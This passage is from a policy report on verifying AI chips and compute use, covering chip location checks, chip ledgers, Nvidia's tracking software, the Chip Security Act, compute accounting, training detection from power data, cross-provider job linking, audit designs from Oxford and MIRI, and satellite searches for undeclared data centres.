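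Chip counts can also miss small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and company records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts, so a ledger that records contracts by their main item would omit them.

Accounting for every chip would not have shown who was using them either. Megaspeed rented Nvidia chips to the Chinese company Alibaba, and US rules at the time allowed such rentals outside China, as Thairath Online notes.

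### How a chip can prove where it is

Site visits are slow, and an operator can move the chips after the inspectors leave. Location verification lets a monitor check a chip's position repeatedly from a distance. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research group IAPS, compares several methods and finds that the most promising ones measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Satellite navigation is less suitable because its signals are weak inside data centres and easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

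The check works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into the chip and keeps a matching public key that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the random number with its private key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Because the number was new, an old recording of the chip's reply would fail.
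5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal had at most t/2 milliseconds for each direction. The distance d therefore satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t/2 = 100t km

If the signal travels by cable, a round trip of 1 millisecond puts the chip within about 100 km. Network equipment and winding cable routes can only lengthen the delay, so a chip may seem farther away than it is but not closer. Radio and laser signals travel through the air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a limit that also covers those links is 150 km per millisecond of round trip.

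Suppose a developer says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and the monitor has a server in Singapore. If a chip replies within 5 milliseconds, it is no more than 500 km from the server, or 750 km by the stricter calculation. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so the monitor can rule out China without learning which building the chip is in. This is harder for chips near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even with a server in the same city, the monitor would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within the calculated distance of each one.

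The chip also takes time to produce the signature. If this takes 5 milliseconds and the server counts it as travel time, a chip next door could seem to be 500 km away. The monitor can subtract the shortest time that chip model needs to sign, but subtracting more could make a distant chip seem closer than it is.

The hardware for a basic version already exists. According to Transformer, modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and researchers have demonstrated timing checks on H100s using ordinary cloud servers. The same article cites IAPS estimates that the software update might cost less than $1 million and that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, far less than the chips in a single large data centre.

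### What a location check leaves uncovered

A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected, so the check gives no information while the chip is being shipped from the factory or stored before its first use. Transformer reports that investigators have found smuggling usually happens in transit. The monitor would learn that a chip had been smuggled only when it failed to reply from its destination. Every shipment therefore needs a deadline for the first reply, and someone should look for any chip that misses it.

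Chips can also stop responding for innocent reasons, such as repairs and network faults. Suppose these affect 1 per cent of a fleet of 100,000 chips on an average day. If 500 more chips disappear, the number not responding rises from about 1,000 to 1,500, which the monitor might attribute to an unusual number of faults. The monitor can identify diverted chips more reliably by recording how long each chip has been silent, since most repaired chips come back online and diverted ones do not. The owner of a chip that has been silent for a month, for example, could have to show it to an inspector or return it to the manufacturer. This rule needs to cover broken chips too, or owners will usually explain missing chips by saying they broke.

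The check also doesn't cover chips that lack the necessary software or whose makers don't take part. Nvidia designed its location feature for Blackwell chips first and in December 2025 was still exploring support for the two older generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere, according to TRT World. Nvidia's software gives a monitor no information about accelerators made by AMD, Google or Huawei. A ledger should include all these chips in its total, marked "not checked remotely", and monitors should rely on site visits to check them.

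A prompt reply is evidence of a chip's location only if the chip's private key has not been extracted. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that another device could use an extracted key to answer from the approved location while the chip is somewhere else.

### Identity without the label

Inspectors who count chips in person need to identify each chip. A printed serial number is not enough, because somebody can move the label, and a number on a server does not prove that the original chips are still inside. Tom's Hardware reports that US authorities have uncovered cases in which companies removed chips from servers after an inspection. During a visit, an inspector can have each chip sign a new random number to prove its identity, then check that identity against the ledger. Remote checks between visits make it harder to remove chips after the inspector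 leaves.

A signature doesn't help once someone has extracted the key, so some researchers want to identify the hardware itself. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its fingerprint, a pattern of physical characteristics that differs between chips of the same model. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests.

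Whether this would work for a national ledger depends on how inspectors use it. To check a chip's claimed identity, an inspector needs to compare it with only one stored fingerprint, but identifying an unlabelled chip would require comparing it with every fingerprint on file. With 100,000 chips on file and a false match rate of one in 10,000, that search would produce about ten wrong matches. Small-scale tests provide little evidence about error rates that low. A developer of the method would also need to show that fingerprints remain stable as chips age and that nobody can imitate them.

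### Chips outside the ledger

A ledger started today would omit chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes establishing an initial inventory through declarations and inspections or through monitoring at the factories, then tracking the chips with cameras or location checks. Inspectors could start counting immediately if states let them in. Otherwise, the initial inventory is an estimate, and its error carries into every later total.

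Domestic production is the largest gap, because there may be no foreign seller whose accounts could replace the missing customs records. Public figures for China are poor. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, puts Huawei's capacity at 200,000 AI chips a year but does not date the figure. Huawei allegedly obtained 2 million chips from TSMC, which would equal ten years of production at that rate if both figures count the same kind of chip. A monitor that relied on factory capacity alone could have underestimated Huawei's supply many times over. Until somebody can inspect the factories, the monitor should report domestic production as a separate range instead of adding a single guess to the ledger.

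Second-hand and consumer hardware is widely scattered. In December 2025, Nvidia said that millions of controlled GPUs were in use in businesses, homes and schools, according to CNews' *В США арестовали китайцев за нелегальный вывоз чипов на $160 млн* (2025). Nvidia also said that even second-hand sales of older products faced strict checks. But it can check a resale only if it learns of it, and a school that sells its old computers has no reason to tell the manufacturer.

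Registering all of these chips would be intrusive and would probably fail. A monitor can concentrate on dealers who collect them in quantity, since a warehouse with thousands of suitable cards might contribute meaningfully to a large training run, while one gaming computer would add almost nothing. Dealers could report bulk sales in the same way as manufacturers. Small private sales would go unreported, so the ledger should include a rough estimate of the total computing capacity sold this way.

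### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that data-centre operators can choose to use. The software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them with a certificate built into each chip, and sends them to Nvidia's servers for checking, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register.

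For most of the following year, Nvidia avoided saying whether the software could help against smuggling. In November, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that Nvidia had confirmed to Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in. The article also relayed an MIT Technology Review interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could comply with the bill but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account.

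On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia said the software verifies each chip's location and authenticity so that export officials can audit them, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to only some of these providers and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

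Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so even if all the covered chips were Blackwells, they would make up only about 1 per cent of that. Coverage should grow as the new requirement takes effect, but the records come from the company that sells the chips. The New York Times investigation reported that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. Nvidia's block list also did not stop the shipments to Megaspeed's subsidiary. An auditor should therefore ask for the signed replies and timings as well as Nvidia's summary, and use some servers that Nvidia does not run.

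The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, and by November the Senate had included the Act in its annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to keep the Act in the final text. The Act was not yet law because Congress had not passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

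Eastland says the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Infobae reports that the bill would accept site inspections, sworn statements by companies or automatic location signals. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not force companies to install tracking technology, recognised some existing business practices as sufficient, and let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules.

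How much the Act would improve a chip ledger therefore depends on the rules Commerce writes. Signed replies would provide new evidence, whereas a sworn statement would mostly repeat what the buyer told the seller. Either way, the Act covers exports from the United States, so it would not help count the chips China makes itself.

### Objections from Nvidia and from China

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza, a security specialist at the chip-design company Synopsys, says that most ways of tracking a device in real time need radio or network technology and a map of known transmitters.

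Timing checks avoid most of that work, because they use the data centre's existing network connection and a key already in the chip. It is also hard to argue that location checks cannot work at all when Nvidia has decided to require its own software abroad. The objection is still strong for older chips and for tampering by a well-funded state, since nobody has demonstrated at scale that the checks can resist such tampering. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that automatic signals were the cheapest of the bill's three options.

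Nvidia has also argued against building "kill switches" or backdoors into its chips. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked the company whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denies. A timing check needs neither a kill switch nor access to the data a chip is processing. According to the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill states that it does not require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's function, such as kill switches and geofencing.

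That answers the technical complaint but not the broader one about trust. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, points out in Geo News' *New Nvidia software to help trace AI chips' location* that internet addresses and timestamps can reveal a device's location even if the chip has no tracking hardware. Fleet Intelligence also collects power and temperature readings, which a timing check does not need. Foreign customers may reasonably object to sending those readings to an American company, and some could turn to Huawei instead. A monitor could reduce the problem by collecting only the signed reply and its response time, and by letting servers in several countries run the check.

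Nvidia also disputes the need for such measures. Infobae reports that in October 2026 the company called the diversion of controlled products "insignificant", but Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier argued that Blackwell systems were too heavy to smuggle. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* reports that Taiwanese prosecutors have since charged nine people, one of whom had asked for a driver with a forklift, over a scheme to smuggle 74 servers containing Blackwell chips to China.

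Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. This might make a diverted chip useless, whereas the Chip Security Act would only help officials locate it. But a chip that cannot work without permission is much closer to the kill switch that Nvidia and China object to, and the reassurance in the current bill would no longer address their objections.

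## Checking declared data centres and cloud accounts for undeclared training

A chip ledger can show that 10,000 H100s are in a declared data centre, but not what they are computing. The operator could run an undeclared training job between its declared ones, and a cloud customer could do the same on rented chips. To catch either, an auditor adds up the declared work, compares the total with what the chips could have done, and then checks whether the declarations are true.

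### Compute accounting

The comparison is called compute accounting. If the declared jobs explain a high enough share of the computing, Baker and colleagues point out, the operator cannot have carried out a large undeclared run on those chips. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, at 40 per cent utilisation, the total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If records explain only 90 per cent of the roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP performed in a quarter, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP is unexplained, which is too little to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. But at that rate, the unexplained computing reaches about 10^25 FLOP in ten months. An auditor who restarts the count every quarter would miss this, so the unexplained total has to carry over from one quarter to the next.

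The larger the fleet, the better the records need to be:

| Fleet | Capacity in 90 days | Gap that could hide 10^25 FLOP | Gap that could hide 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 32 per cent | None (beyond the fleet's capacity) |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP | 0.32 per cent | 3.2 per cent |

If one owner has ten sites with 10,000 chips each, checks on those sites must be as precise as checks on a single site with 100,000 chips, because the owner could hide a tenth of an undeclared training run at each site.

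An operator can hide some work by understating utilisation. Suppose it reports that a job kept all 10,000 chips busy for 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation. If the job really ran at 40 per cent, it finished in 67.5 days and left 22.5 days free, enough for almost 8 × 10^24 FLOP of other work. One option that Baker and colleagues list is to assume that declared jobs ran efficiently. The operator then gains nothing by exaggerating how long a job took, but an honest operator with slow software will have to explain the unaccounted-for chip time.

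Chips also do some calculations twice, because training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor who ignores the repeated work will mistake the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP for undeclared computation, while one who accepts any claim of repeated work may miss undeclared computation of that size. Declarations should therefore give the FLOP both with and without repeated work, and the auditor should test the figure that includes it.

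Audit records also need to account for idle chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove that it had not trained a model above some threshold, by showing that its verified jobs used all of its data centres' capacity and that none of them contributed to such a run. A proposed security processor could confirm that any remaining chips were idle or offline, which the auditor would otherwise have to take on the operator's word.

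Five kinds of check can test the individual entries:

| Check | What it registers | Access it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Who rents the chips | The provider's account and payment records | Developers behind front companies, and the provider's own jobs |
| Workload classification | Whether a job resembles training | The provider's usage figures, or a power sensor | Training without the usual pattern |
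| Linking related jobs | Parts that together exceed a threshold | Records pooled from all providers | Parts rented under names that nobody has connected |
| Re-running a sample | Declared jobs whose results do not match | Code, data and the model itself | Jobs that are not on the list |
| Recording network traffic | Data entering or leaving a group of servers | The cables, and constant guarding of the site | Work whose data stays inside the group |

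### Identifying the customer

The coverage map had no column for cloud providers' rental records. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes using those records to detect compute structuring, which means splitting a job among accounts or providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from banking, where people split large transactions to avoid the reports that banks must file.

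Seferis and Fist's method starts with the customer's identity. They say cloud providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. To protect privacy, providers could share a code for each customer instead of a legal name, as long as every provider used the same code for the same customer.

These details identify an account holder, who may be acting for somebody else. As with Megaspeed's subsidiary, a name alone is not enough, so the provider should also record who owns the customer and who pays the bill. Customer identification still can't detect anything a provider does with its own chips, because there is no customer.

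### Telling training from other work

The auditor next needs to know which jobs could be training. Seferis and Fist use three figures that a provider can obtain without reading the customer's code: the total operations the job could have performed, the operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. They classify a job as "training" if it exceeds the thresholds for all three, or if the customer declares it to be training. Otherwise, the job is "potentially training" if it exceeds one or two thresholds and "non-training" if it exceeds none.

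For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, they suggest setting the first level at 10^24 so that the method also detects parts of a divided run. They would set the second low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. Performing 10^26 operations in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or some 2,600 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguises cannot defeat this test because they only add activity. A customer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot service, but the training still needs as many operations. But a real chatbot service running on 3,000 H100s also exceeds the second level. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training. For the EU's threshold, which is a tenth as high, the level would fall to about 260 H100s, and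 inspectors would have many more lawful customers to investigate.

Power sensors could narrow the list. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use falls during each exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that looks for the cycle in the power supply of a whole data centre and follows it as its speed drifts. The software needs at least two power readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so the hourly readings in the earlier example of nineteen data centres would be too infrequent.

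In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. It also raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of the five-minute periods when the site was doing its declared work, which would mean about three false alarms a day at a lawful site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the readings into a single test, which raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

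They also tried eight ways of disguising training. The only one that worked well was to vary greatly how much work the chips did in each cycle. The most effective version escaped detection for a full day in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small experiment on a real chip it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If that held at frontier scale, which nobody has tested, a hidden run would use nearly twice as much compute, so the gap it left in the accounts would be nearly twice as large.

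All the power readings in this work are simulated. The model of training power draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the model of inference (running a finished model) themselves and have not checked it against real readings. Some lawful work, such as processing requests in large batches, may have a similar cycle. Batteries that smooth a site's power use could also hide the cycle from the meter, and the auditor would then need a second meter between the batteries and the chips. Sites that are allowed to train small models are harder to check, because the software would detect that training too, without showing which run produced the signal or how large it was.

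Sensors on individual chips provide more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, summarises two earlier studies in which software that had learned from examples identified AI training with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. In one, detection fell to 43 per cent against a disguise that the software had not learned to recognise. Kimpson therefore tried instead to record the current that a chip draws during declared work and flag anything that looks different.

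On one Nvidia H200, this check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second readings taken during hidden training. In continuous monitoring it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip at a 10,000-chip site raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. They would probably have to ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised alarms at once, as should happen during a large hidden training run.

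An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. A lack of alarms can also mislead, because the check depends on honest recordings of the declared work. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings that set the alarm level, the check completely missed one of the hidden runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

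Kimpson recommends that auditors witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with training runs that resemble the declared work as closely as a hidden run would. A check based on recordings from a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The experiment used one small model on one chip, so it doesn't show how many recordings a site serving hundreds of models would need.

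### Linking jobs across accounts and providers

Suppose a developer splits a run of 10^26 FLOP into twenty consecutive jobs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, each below both the EU and California thresholds. Seferis and Fist would classify each job as at least "potentially training", then add up the customer's consecutive jobs. They would flag the customer for inspection if the total or the average speed exceeded the threshold.

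The method adds together jobs that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because copies of a model that train in parallel must keep sharing updates. It then repeats the calculation for combinations of consecutive and parallel jobs.

A large total does not prove that the jobs are related, because a company that trained twenty unrelated models would reach the same figure. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to find out whether each job started from the model the previous one saved, and the provider does not normally have access to that information.

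Seferis and Fist make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can measure the main features of each job while protecting the customer's privacy.
3. Providers know who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The fourth assumption is the furthest from current practice. They say that providers already have most of the necessary information but only partly share it, and that the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. The first assumption could also fail as more companies build large data centres, because a provider that did not take part could host the missing parts of a training run split between providers.

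The paper argues that detection is feasible if the assumptions hold. It does not test the method on real provider data or simulated jobs, so it gives no rate for missed runs or false alarms. Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets of cloud jobs are unrepresentative of frontier training. A trial would need at least two large providers to cooperate. They could split some known training runs between them and check whether the method linked the parts of each run.

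The method has two gaps even in theory. It adds up each customer's jobs separately, so it cannot connect jobs rented through two front companies unless somebody has already linked the companies. It also discards jobs it labels "non-training" before looking for connections, so it would miss a run divided into enough small parallel jobs.

A developer can divide a training run more finely if the parts need to communicate less often. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that reduced communication about 500-fold, but these used only four servers with eight chips each, on models of at most 1 billion parameters. They argue that at frontier scale the remaining traffic would still be large and regular enough to detect. They concede that this detection method would fail if the parts could train with almost no communication, and some newer training methods, including reinforcement learning, may come closer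 to that.

### Re-running a random sample

Even a job that looks like inference and comes from a known customer may not be what the operator declared. The auditor can check by rerunning part of it and comparing the result with the recorded one. Rerunning every job would take roughly a second data centre, so the auditor reruns a random sample.

If a share f of the records is false and the auditor checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

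1 − (1 − f)^n

As with missing chips, if 1 per cent of records are false, 299 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the operator has a hundred thousand records or ten billion. If 0.1 per cent are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. These figures assume that checking a false record always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the auditor needs 598 checks instead of 299.

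Records also vary in how much computing they represent. Suppose an operator has a million records and disguises a hidden run as 100 large ones, which together account for 10 per cent of the site's computing. Then 0.01 per cent of the records are false, and an auditor who checks 299 records, each equally likely to be chosen, has about a 3 per cent chance of finding a false one. If the chance of choosing a record is proportional to the computing it represents, f becomes 10 per cent, and 29 checks are enough for a 95 per cent chance.

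Here too, the auditor must sample from a complete list, because an unrecorded job cannot be selected. Compute accounting tests whether the list is complete, because omitted jobs leave a gap between the compute listed and the chips' capacity. Sampling then tests whether the listed jobs are real.

The operator must also commit to the list before it learns which records the auditor will choose. It can do this by giving the auditor a hash of each record, which is a short code calculated from the record's data. If the operator later changes a record, the record will no longer match its hash. The auditor can't work out a record's contents from the hash.

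### The Oxford and MIRI designs

To re-run a job, the auditor needs the model, the data and perhaps customers' private messages. Few companies and no army would hand these to a rival government. Two designs are meant to let an auditor check the work without seeing the model, data or messages.

The first proposal, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), suggests that an operator's data centre produce hashes of the code, data and models it uses. The operator later sends the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected and jointly guard. Computers there confirm that the originals match the hashes, check whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

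There are two ways to produce trustworthy hashes. One uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that lets them prove what they ran while keeping the data secret. The other uses new devices in the data centre's network that hash everything passing through. Harack and colleagues think the network devices might take as little as several months of focused work, far less than adding new features to the chips. They suggest using both methods in parallel, so that a flaw in one would not compromise the other.

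The proposal deliberately makes the pessimistic assumptions that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues conclude that an agreement to regulate computing in data centres could not be verified today, but could become verifiable after five years of serious effort. They acknowledge that the cost and difficulty of installing the network devices at scale are still unclear.

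The second design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from 2026, also relies on network devices but keeps the confidential data at the operator's own site. It works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps hash all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers.
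2. The hashes travel to the auditor along an optical fibre that also sends a copy to the operator, who can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The operator keeps the original data, or the means to reproduce it, along with a list of the jobs it came from.
4. The auditor later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the site.
5. At least three computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the auditor and a third party, re-run the job and check it against the rules.
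6. If the computers agree, they release a minimal result, such as a pass or the hashes of the suspicious data.

An operator that cannot supply matching data fails the check. If the data match but the job produces a different result, the two sides investigate, since the cause might be a technical fault.

The design needs several computers because nobody can reliably prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw. Each side relies on a machine it trusts, and both inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy the signal. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

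Network taps do not register data that stays inside a group of servers. This matters less for inference, because a group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and users' requests and the model's answers have to cross its boundary. A training run may occupy an entire cluster, so the auditor would have to treat the cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it. Cankaya lists the second option as an open research question. The design is therefore better suited to confirming that a site does only inference than to checking a site where some training is allowed. It also does not help find undeclared sites.

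### Why a small leak may be tolerable

An operator could try to get data past the taps by radio, by sound, or through the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) finds that limiting such leaks to a few kilobits per second would be far cheaper than stopping them completely. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, or 5.6 × 10^11 bits, and would take more than three and a half years to send at 5 kilobits per second. Training updates shared between servers over the same link would move just as slowly.

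Even a leak of 5 kilobits per second can carry about 54 megabytes a day, enough for short messages such as computer code or written answers from a hidden model. MIRI suggests adding other defences, such as wiping the servers' memory at regular intervals. It expects metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and surprise inspections to keep leaks small enough, and the parts to cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster. These expectations come from a three-week survey of existing research, not from a test.

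The operator has less room for error when protecting its own secrets. The sealed computers hold models and customer data alongside equipment that the auditor trusts and the operator does not. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from these computers could matter, and recommends protecting them much more strictly than the main servers.

### Doubts about sampling, repeatability and proofs

The case for sampling assumes that the likely discovery of a single false record will deter an operator who wants to cheat secretly. Critics of the MIRI design answer that one failed check deters nobody if honest operators also fail checks. If 1 per cent of an operator's records are false and the auditor checks 299, about three should fail. But if the test also wrongly fails 1 per cent of honest records, an innocent operator would have about three failures too. A cheating operator could pass off its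 failures as test errors and wait for the auditor to get used to dismissing them.

Cankaya proposes measuring the usual false alarms before the system goes into use, then agreeing on steps for investigating a failure until both sides know whether it was an error or a violation. The draft does not say what those steps would be or how few false alarms the system must produce, so the critics have the stronger argument for now. The problem is most serious where AI software has to judge what a job was for, and less serious where computers only have to confirm that two results are identical.

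Repeating a computation does not guarantee identical results either, because AI chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the answer slightly. One critic argued that exact repetition would require an operator to freeze all its software and revalidate it after each update, which would penalise honest work and drive it to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replies that an operator can keep its normal software if it avoids a few unpredictable operations and records the chip type, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many requests they processed together. A proof of concept reproduced the results of Qwen3 4B, an openly released model with 4 billion parameters.

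The critic accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. To repeat one step, the auditor needs a copy of the model and its training state at that moment, which one estimate puts at 10 to 20 terabytes for a large model. Defenders point out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses repeatable software in training with little reported slowdown, and that the American company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of about 5 per cent. This addresses most of the complaint about speed, but not the one about storage. An auditor could start with inference and examine finished models separately, though that would leave the training itself unchecked.

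Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for sealed computers. They show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret data used in it. The usual objection is that producing one takes far too long. Cankaya cites a system that needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (pieces of text).

An auditor can reduce the computing needed for proofs by checking only a random sample of the declared work. If each proof takes 803 seconds, one chip can produce about 108 a day, and 100 chips can produce nearly 11,000. If every proof in a sample of that size succeeds, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the declared work is false. Those 100 chips would be 0.05 per cent of the chips in a 200,000-chip data centre.

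These figures are for a model much smaller than frontier models, and proofs for larger models would take longer. Current proof systems hide the model's parameters but usually reveal its design, which developers may consider a trade secret. The systems compute with whole numbers, so their results differ slightly from those of a normal AI chip, and reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is still an unsolved problem. Programming errors in some earlier systems have let false statements pass as true.

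## Searching for undeclared data centres

Compute accounting and re-run jobs work only at sites the monitor already knows about. To find an undeclared data centre, the monitor has to search among all the other buildings in a country. Satellite images and power records can cover a large area cheaply but raise many false alarms. An inspection can establish whether a site is an undeclared data centre, but it is slow and needs the host's consent. It therefore makes sense to screen broadly first, compare the suspicious sites with other records, look for people who know about them, and inspect only the few that remain.

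### What satellites can pick out

A large AI data centre usually needs outdoor equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how it tracks data centres, lists three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes these features in more detail and how analysts can misread them.

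| Feature | Appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Main hall | The largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof | A warehouse looks similar, but has lorries and loading bays along its edges |
| Cooling plant | Rows or blocks of units with circular fans on top | Some designs have no visible fans, and water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in regular rows beside the hall | Air-cooled chillers are also box-shaped, but have fans |
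| Substation | A grey concrete lot with steel frames and transformers | It may serve a neighbouring factory, and in hot countries it may be indoors |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | A distant power plant may supply the site instead |

Analysts can identify most of this equipment in images whose pixels cover 50 centimetres or less, though they usually need pixels smaller than 30 centimetres to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, so photographing a whole country would be very expensive. Epoch AI saves some of this cost by using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Their ten-metre pixels are too coarse to show a fan but can show freshly cleared land and large new buildings. An analyst can then buy sharp images of only those places.

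Heat can also help identify data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. In March 2026, the satellite company SatVu launched a thermal camera with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to show useful details of buildings and cooling equipment, but leaves the testing to future research. Many other industrial buildings also give off heat at all hours, so a monitor would need to know how often it would mistake them for data centres.

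The Federation of American Scientists says that finding even a very large data centre in ordinary images may not be feasible without already knowing its location, because the buildings can look too generic. Its guidance applies to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller sites may occupy existing offices or industrial buildings and show none of the usual features.

### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite images on two known sites. The first was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the builder Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in October 2024. The study compared Khazna's announcements with Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images taken between May 2024 and November 2025.

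| Khazna's statement | What the images showed |
|---|---|
| 15 October 2024: work has begun | The day before, the outline of the site and disturbed ground were already visible |
| 21 April 2025: the steel structures are complete | On 3 April the foundations were unfinished, and on 22 August the steel frame still appeared incomplete |
| October 2024: the site will operate by the third quarter of 2025 | Construction in 2025 was too far behind for that date |
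| April 2025: the first phase will finish in December 2026 | Progress was consistent with the new date |

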